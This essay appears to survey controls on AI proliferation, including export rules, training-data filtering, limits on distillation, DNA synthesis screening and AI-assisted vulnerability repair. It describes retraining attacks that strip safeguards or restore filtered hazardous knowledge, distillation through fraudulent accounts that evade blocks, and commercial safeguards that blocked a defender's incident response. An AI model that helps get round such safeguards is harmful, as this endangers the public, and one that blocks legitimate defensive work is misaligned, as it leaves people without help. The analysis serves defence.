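China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. They would restrict exports of the core technology of other models that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026).

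Unlike a compute threshold, the ranking rule covers the leading models however little compute they took. But it works better for restricting the frontier than for restricting a fixed level of capability. A model below the other two limits would no longer be restricted once it fell to eleventh place, even though it was just as dangerous.

The exemption for technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers leaves a larger gap. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit and DeepSeek V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but 南风窗 expects neither to face real restrictions because their developers have published the weights. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model that also exceeds the parameter limit, is not exempt. A government can't take back what has already been published, but the exemption covers the models that are easiest to misuse. Regulators had earlier discussed limiting foreign downloads of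 model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The October draft would instead simplify licences for open-source exports.

The new rules seem mainly intended to keep valuable technology under Chinese ownership. 南风窗 traces them partly to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent. Its developer moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta, but Chinese authorities blocked the deal. Such rules could slow foreign companies that want to buy Chinese know-how, but they do little to control a capability that anyone can download.

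### Two historical tests

Nuclear weapons research is the strongest precedent for keeping science secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making the weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government decides otherwise. This "born secret" rule applies even to private researchers who have never seen a classified document. The courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

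Secrecy did not keep the basic design of the atomic bomb from others. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and in the 1960s an American weapons laboratory found that a few young physicists could produce a credible design from public sources. Nuclear weapons have stayed rare largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make. The comparison therefore supports secrecy about AI methods only while builders also need something scarce, such as a large stock of chips, and does not support it for methods that work on ordinary hardware.

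American controls on cryptography are a guide to what may happen if dangerous AI capabilities no longer require large amounts of computing power. Until 1996, the rules on arms exports covered encryption software, and over several decades the government placed secrecy orders on hundreds of patent applications related to cryptography. Scher and colleagues say the export rules held back private development and use. But the software ran on any computer, and it spread anyway. The encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and supporters later exported its code as a printed book. American companies also sold foreign customers deliberately weakened products, which left those customers easier to attack.

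The comparison with encryption controls fails for different reasons. Anyone who receives an encryption program can use it immediately, whereas someone who learns a training method still needs data, skill and at least a few chips. Wide use of encryption also makes most people safer, so the government was restricting a defence. It would have a stronger case for restricting a method that mainly helped people build dangerous systems.

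Scientists have sometimes limited their own research. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. AI companies have much more money at stake than those biologists did, and they are racing one another.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

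Since users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could instead prevent a model from learning dangerous information. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the full text for some models and a version without documents related to biological threats for others.

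The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list written by another AI model. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, which removed about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the specialised text used in the final stage. A milder version passed the flagged final-stage documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced the loss to 5% of that text. This added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

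The researchers tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using published multiple-choice questions on topics such as how flu viruses mutate to spread through the air. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, which didn't show the options together. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

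The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The models regained little of it over 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps had been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

That is an impressive improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. By the usual rule of thumb, it used 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 2.3 × 10^22 needed to train the model. Anyone who could run it could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than compute. The biology texts and test questions they used came from a set that cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble.

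Filtering also fails when a model can look things up. The filtered models made good use of a passage that contained the answer, so an AI agent with a search tool might find what its developer had left out of the training data. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, largely prevented models from using such passages. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

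The experiment used small models that couldn't process images and had no training as chatbots or agents. Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Filtering would probably do little to limit hacking skills, which draw on ordinary programming knowledge that developers want their models to have. Developers can also add hacking skills in post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

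### Tiered access to hazardous data

Filtering training data works only if the developer cooperates. If hundreds of groups can train a capable biology model, some will use every document they can find, so restricting access to the data becomes more important.

Biosecurity researchers have proposed sorting biological data into levels, similar to the biosafety levels used for laboratories. Most data would stay open. A small part, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread between people, would be available only to researchers who had proved their identity and explained their purpose. They might have to analyse the most dangerous data on secure computers that don't allow copying.

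Scientists already use simple versions of this. Researchers have to apply for the biology texts that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks, and the team did not release the documents it had filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge out of its model and store it in a separate database that the model could access only for trusted users, so a trusted vaccine researcher would lose little. This requires a closed model, because someone running an open-weight one could connect it to any database they had obtained.

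Data may be easier to protect than methods. A talented programmer with a few chips can rediscover an algorithm, but reproducing measurements of a dangerous virus takes a laboratory, trained staff and a willingness to risk infection. But tiered access would mainly protect new results, because decades of papers are already public. It would also slow legitimate work, especially in countries where scientists have fewer ways to prove their credentials. Delays during an outbreak could lead to deaths, so the system would need a fast route for emergencies.

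### Limits on distillation

Without distillation, followers would have to pay for more of their own development, though nobody has measured how much this would slow them. One study, which left out known distilled models, found that compute needs fell 6× a year. Another, which included them, found a median of 16× a year. If distillation explained the whole difference, preventing it would mean that one consumer chip could start to reproduce a 10^26 FLOP system after 5.8 years instead of 3.7. The true effect is probably smaller, because the studies also used different methods.

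According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, compared with the trillions that developers use in the first stage of training. A developer that copies a model this way therefore still needs a capable base model. It saves mostly on the later stages, where good examples of reasoning and tool use are expensive. Anthropic adds that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

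By September the reported numbers were much larger. One Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies described resellers who hide their customers' identities, and software that switches to another route when an American company blocks one.

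Companies can close suspicious accounts, check customers' identities and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning. They have much less control over conversations that a copier buys from third parties, because the original user may have been an ordinary paying customer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to stop than direct copying.

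The US government has also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. This may cost Chinese companies some sales, but it doesn't stop them from copying. China's commerce ministry condemned the order and credited Chinese companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Each government benefits if its own explanation is believed. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's AI sector as a whole. There is little sign so far that countermeasures have widened the three-month gap between the leading open-weight and closed models, though the gap might have been narrower without them. Limits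 on distillation also can't protect a capability that an open-weight model already has, because anyone can run that model and collect its answers.

### Civil liberties and independent rediscovery

These controls differ greatly in how much they restrict people. A developer who filters training data restricts nobody's speech. The draft treaty would make it illegal to teach or publish some kinds of computer science, perhaps punishable by prison, and officials would question researchers and inspect their work. Scher acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

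Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race would be worse for freedom, because it could put perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a serious argument if a ban would prevent superintelligence. But if a ban only drove the research into secret state programmes, the public would lose some freedom and still face a dangerous concentration of power.

A ban could also interfere with safety research. Work that makes models more reliable often makes them more capable, so cautious universities might avoid both kinds of research. Small developers would suffer most because they depend on published safety methods.

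Critics can object, with good historical support, that secrecy is pointless because somebody else will make the same discovery. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list took almost no computation to develop, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

Rediscovery may become harder. The compute that researchers used to develop new methods grew about 2.5× a year, and Barnett calculates that if the trends continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s, which few small groups have. But researchers may have used much more compute than they needed, and AI systems that do research could make rediscovery easier again.

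The objection is therefore strong against any plan to keep a method secret forever, but weaker against a plan to delay its spread. A ten-month delay can be valuable if defenders know what is coming. A company with a dangerous new method could keep the details secret while telling governments what the method makes possible.

### Which controls survive in each case

| Control | Cheap running | Cheap reproduction | Cheap frontier |
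|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrecy | Slows the next models, but not use of those already public | Delays followers by months | Could matter enormously, but one leak may end it |
| Research bans | Slow the next models | Slow the fall in compute needs if inspectors can find small projects | Work only if they prevent the discovery or keep it from spreading |
| Filtered training data | Helps against biological misuse if all leading open-weight developers do it | Fails against developers who skip it | Fails against developers who skip it |
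| Restricted hazardous data | Helps, especially with new data | Becomes more important | Helps unless AI can work out the missing facts |
| Limits on distillation | No effect on weights already public | Raise followers' costs | Little effect, since nobody needs a stronger model to copy |

Restrictions on hazardous data would lose the least effectiveness, because they don't depend on training requiring large amounts of computing power. But they apply only to biology and perhaps a few similar fields, and would not address fraud or a misaligned system. Of the controls in the table, only secrecy and research bans could keep many careless developers from building advanced AI once training it takes little computing power. Both would have to be in place before the discovery that makes such training possible, when governments would find them hardest to justify.

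## Oversight of distribution and use

Even when many people can train or obtain a capable model, governments can still act on the steps between the model and its victims. A developer publishes the weights, a website hosts them, another company rents out the computers that run them, and an app store and a payment company help sell apps built on them. Any of these businesses can refuse to take part, as can a company that sells something an attack needs, such as synthetic DNA. "Nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, can depend on nearly every step, so they are a useful test of what acting at each step can prevent.

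### The decision to release

Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the European think tank CFG, gives two early examples. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent under $600 turning LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. They took it offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

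CFG recommends staged release for high-risk models, which is roughly what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. But CFG would identify those models mainly by their training compute, with frequent updates to the rules.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk, in which case they must test it and reduce the risks. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this does not remove copies that others have already downloaded. Kembery (2024) points out in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that developers of models below the compute threshold mostly decide for themselves whether a release is safe, and that there is no accepted standard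 for doing so.

The US government sees some models before the public does. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving it access up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether early access has prevented any harm. Early access also depends on the government being able to pressure the developer, which is much harder with a Chinese company or a small, unknown group.

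### Hosting sites, cloud companies, app stores and payments

Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, can remove a model or let its developer approve each user. Removal makes a model harder to find, but anyone who has the file can post it elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face by July.

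Civitai had acted partly under pressure from payment companies. A commercial site that can't take cards loses much of its income, so a few payment companies can influence many sites. But they have little influence over people who share models for free, and they can use the same power against lawful material that they find embarrassing.

App stores have similar power over the businesses they list, if they use it. Apple and Google both prohibit nudification apps, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Both companies then removed some.

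Cloud companies know who is paying but often don't know what the customer is running. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives data centres another reason to find out where big customers have their headquarters, but it doesn't cover small customers. Five H100s, enough to run GLM-5.2, rent for perhaps $10 to $20 an hour, and a criminal who rents them looks like any small software company. Customer checks are therefore better at finding a large training run, or an operation running thousands of copies of a model, than a single attack.

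A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also watch for misuse and close accounts. This is useful against careless criminals but less so against an organised group, as Anthropic's discovery of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Under the agreement described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies also may not put a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content. A general image generator that readily undresses people in photographs could therefore break the law even if it isn't sold for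 that purpose.

Users can often undo an open-weight model's safeguards with further training, so it is unclear what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Few open-weight image models could comply with a rule that requires safeguards nobody can remove. If regulators instead accept safeguards that take an afternoon to remove, the rule will mostly affect people who wouldn't have tried to remove them.

The ban also applies to "deployers", the Act's word for those who use an AI system, but the definition excludes purely personal, non-professional use. Someone who runs an image model at home may still break criminal laws on making or sharing such pictures, but the AI Act is aimed at businesses. Regulating businesses could still prevent much of the harm, since a teenager who would tap a button in an app may never install a model. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

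Governments can also limit the damage from nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images by controlling where they appear. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The rule applies whether the image was made with a commercial app or on a private computer, but it helps only after someone has shared the image and only on platforms that comply.

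### How a supplier checks a DNA order

DNA synthesis screening applies the same idea before the harm happens. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies that build it one nucleotide, or chemical letter, at a time. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus from a computer file still needs the physical DNA, wherever the advice or design came from.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the US think tank IFP, describes a search for the best place to stop biological attacks. The researchers compared more than 200 possible control points, including pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for a pipette. Long, accurate pieces are also hard to make at home. The authors work for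 Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on trusting them.

The supplier's software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It checks both the DNA and the proteins the DNA would produce, because different DNA can code for the same protein, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

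Checking the sequence costs very little, and most of the expense has been in checking the customer. But IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of customer checks from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer with no loss of accuracy. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. Gammack complains that companies that skip the checks can still win business from companies that do them.

IFP also describes a trial in which 153 people with no biology experience spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Language models from mid-2025 gave them no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, though the group with access to models did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP bets that later models will help more. If that is right, more people will be able to use the DNA once they have it, so the supplier's decision will matter more.

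### How much of the market screens

By a common estimate, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen orders voluntarily, carry out about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so the share of companies that screen matters more than their share of output, and IFP thinks the share of companies is still too low. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU.

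IFP's target is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. It bases this on a model in which an attacker chooses a supplier and either gets the DNA or is refused. After a refusal, the attacker may try again unless the police intervene or the attacker gives up. In a simplified version, let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and r the chance that a refusal ends the attempt for good. If the attacker picks suppliers at random, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

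P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r)).

Suppose e is 90% and r is 50%, two figures invented for illustration.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves little, as IFP also found, and later increases achieve more. Reporting attackers matters as much as refusing their orders. If r is zero, meaning nobody reports the attacker and the attacker never gives up, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually at every level of coverage in the table. Success is also certain if the attacker can tell which companies don't screen, so IFP opposes publishing lists of those that do. The simplified model leaves out people who never place an order because they fear getting caught, so it probably understates the benefit of screening.

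### What tests have found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent software developers a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

Suppliers did much worse in a test by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that his team, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies under a false name, and that 36 of them shipped DNA. IFP says that experts hotly debated the method, but that several unpublished studies support the conclusion that screening is inadequate. Good software evidently isn't enough if companies don't use it, don't follow up on its warnings or can't see what a customer has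 ordered elsewhere. Work has only begun on a shared system for spotting patterns in orders across companies.

AI could also help an attacker disguise a dangerous protein by redesigning it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four screening tools on short pieces of redesigned proteins. Developers had already updated all four to cope with such designs. Two worked reliably on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. Some of the researchers work for companies that make the tools or sell DNA, but they acknowledge the main weakness. The software looks for resemblance to known threats, so it would miss a harmful protein that resembled none of them. Current design tools seem largely unable to make a working protein of this kind.

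Companies also need to agree on what counts as dangerous. Four screening systems agreed on just over 80% of 1.1 million test sequences, according to *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*. The project has since written common rules to settle many of the cases where they disagreed.

### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a nonprofit security organisation, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Violators can lose federal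 funding for up to five years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, will have to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised.

Independent testing is a real improvement on the earlier federal framework, which relied on suppliers' own word that they screened. The largest gap is that privately funded buyers can still use any supplier. 王 (2026) reports other criticisms in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work. Certification may also conflict with IFP's advice on secrecy, because researchers have to know which suppliers qualify, and others may find out too.

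A rule in one country can affect suppliers elsewhere. US buyers account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of a German company that adopted better screening for this reason. But the estimate seems to be for a law covering the whole US market, not a condition on research grants.

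Bills in both houses of Congress would create such a law. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA companies Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among supporters of the Senate version. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Supporting it is easy for AI companies because the main duties would fall on other companies.

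California's governor signed a screening law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026) described a version that tied its rules for benchtop machines to the 2024 federal framework, which the White House has since replaced. Mehta and Hopkins report that the EU is considering mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, and may adopt it in 2027. British guidance is voluntary, and a New Zealand bill has stalled. China has no national screening policy, although its largest suppliers say they screen.

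### Private use and the cost of watching it

Someone who downloads a model once and runs it at home needs no cloud account, app store or card payment. The only outside record may be the download of a file that thousands of others also downloaded. A business that sells fake nude pictures to 100,000 customers is much more exposed because it has to advertise, take money and keep a service running. A large fraud or disinformation campaign likewise needs bank or social media accounts that others can close.

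To control private use directly, a government would need software on personal computers that checked what people asked their models and what the models produced. It would also have to stop owners from removing that software. In 2021, Apple announced a far more limited plan for iPhones to check photographs for known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

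Even very accurate monitoring software would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 million people run models at home and 1,000 of them are planning serious harm. If the software detects 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 990 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, such as novelists and security researchers. The most dangerous users would also have the strongest reason to keep an old computer without the software.

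Collecting personal information from people who buy DNA is far less intrusive than reading everyone's conversations with an AI. DNA orders can reveal valuable research, but suppliers collect information only from buyers of one unusual product, most of whom work for an institution that can vouch for them.

### How the controls fare as AI gets cheaper

| Control | Cheap running | Cheap reproduction | Cheap frontier |
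|---|---|---|---|
| Release rules and early government access | Work only before the weights are public | Reach the leading developers, but small followers may escape | Miss developers whom no government knows about |
| Hosting sites | Make models harder for casual users to find | Have more versions to remove | Can't stop private sharing |
| Cloud checks | Find large operations, but not people with a few chips of their own | Also miss small training runs | Limit mainly the number of copies |
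| App stores and payment companies | Work against businesses | Work against businesses, with more of them to check | Work against businesses, with less warning of new uses |
| User accounts | Protect closed models only | Protect only the newest capabilities | Protect little, since attackers can build their own systems |
| DNA screening | Works if enough suppliers take part | Works, but has to stop more attempts | Works unless AI can design threats that the software doesn't recognise |

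DNA screening holds up best because the supplier doesn't need to know which model the customer used. It could even stop a misaligned AI system from ordering DNA if customer checks could detect a false identity. But it covers only one kind of attack, and the U.S. Senate bill itself, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes it as a stopgap. Hacking has no comparable chokepoint. An attacker who already has a model and a computer needs little more than an internet connection and a flaw in someone else's software, which only the people responsible for that software can fix.

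## Societal defence and resilience

Fixing security flaws in software protects people even from attackers whom nobody can identify or cut off from AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such measures adaptation, because they reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They expect controls on developers to become less practical as more people can afford to train capable models, and want adaptation to complement those controls. Two of the colleagues, Heim and Anderljung, also helped make the case for governing AI through compute.

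### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe the path to harm as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Chip controls and release rules act on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the later steps in three ways: avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider effects.

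One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack essential infrastructure. Suppose the group downloads an open-weight model and looks for a way into the computers that run a city's power grid. Avoidance might mean that police in several countries share evidence and arrest the members, or that the grid's operator notices early attempts to get in. If the group continues, defence depends on whether the operator has already fixed the flaws the model can find. If the power fails anyway, remedy means backup generators in hospitals, crews who have practised restarting the grid, and compensation for people who lost income.

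In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and closing the switches by hand. This works no matter what software the attackers use, as long as the grid still has manual switches and people who know how to operate them.

Some invented figures show how the measures combine. Suppose ten groups each have a 20% chance of causing a $5 billion blackout, so the expected loss is $10 billion. If avoidance reduces the number of groups to eight, defence cuts each group's chance of success to 5%, and remedy lowers the cost of a blackout to $2 billion, the expected loss falls to $0.8 billion. But if cheaper AI then raises the number of groups to 80, the expected loss rises to $8 billion, so defences have to keep improving as a capability spreads.

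Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying threats, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking the results. They don't claim that any particular measure is worth its cost. Showing that requires evidence from practice, and more of this evidence comes from cybersecurity than from any other field.

### Project Glasswing

Differential access means giving defenders a powerful capability before attackers can get it. Project Glasswing did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

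The model found flaws that people and ordinary tools had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Anthropic raised the total to at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

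Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair their own products, so only the work on open-source software is publicly visible.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first seemed to leave out important defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, noted in April that the known participants were mainly IT companies, not makers of industrial control equipment such as Siemens or Schneider Electric. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

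Since October, vetted security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, safeguards blocked 46 at the basic defensive level and none at the level for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34. The stricter setting makes misuse harder but can also obstruct defenders. When the model-hosting site Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for help. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, according to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute.

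### Why repair became the bottleneck

A model can flag a possible software flaw in minutes. Somebody then has to confirm that it is real, tell the maintainers, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Much of this work still depends on people, and in open-source software many of them are volunteers.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Few had been fixed partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but several maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of fixes and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

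Later figures show the backlog grew. The table covers open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and fixes come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by the security website Openwall (2026). The November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
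| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken or duplicates, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

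VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and compares them with all 37,966 findings. This is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. VulnCheck's evidence on the quality of reports is more troubling. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. By contrast, the security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The two results can both be correct, because Anthropic counts a bug as real even if the maintainer considers it harmless, and it sends some reports without outside review.

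Organisations that repair their own code can work much faster. Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI can also write patches for open-source projects, but The Hacker News cites two security companies' warnings that these patches can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Aspen Digital reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen below one day. IAPS puts the 2018 average at 2.3 years. Both figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers used. Meanwhile, the median time to completely repair flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43.

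Faster patching alone can't close this gap. If organisations install fixes at a steady rate and half have done so after 43 days, about 98% are still exposed after one day and 23% after 90. Halving the median time would still leave 97% exposed after one day. Defenders also need protection that doesn't depend on any single patch, such as a second login step, separate networks for critical machines, and logs for detecting intruders.

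### The disclosures of October 2026

Several severe flaws became public within a few weeks in October 2026, a period some people called "Black October". On 12 October, GitLab, which many organisations use to store and manage code, released fixes for a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) reports that those fixes did not cover a second flaw with the same score, which required another update later that month. The second flaw affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

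A leak also exposed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, before fixes were ready (*PHP2Shell*, The Hacker News, 2026). *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists several others from the same week, including Linux vulnerabilities that somebody posted in the wrong group chat.

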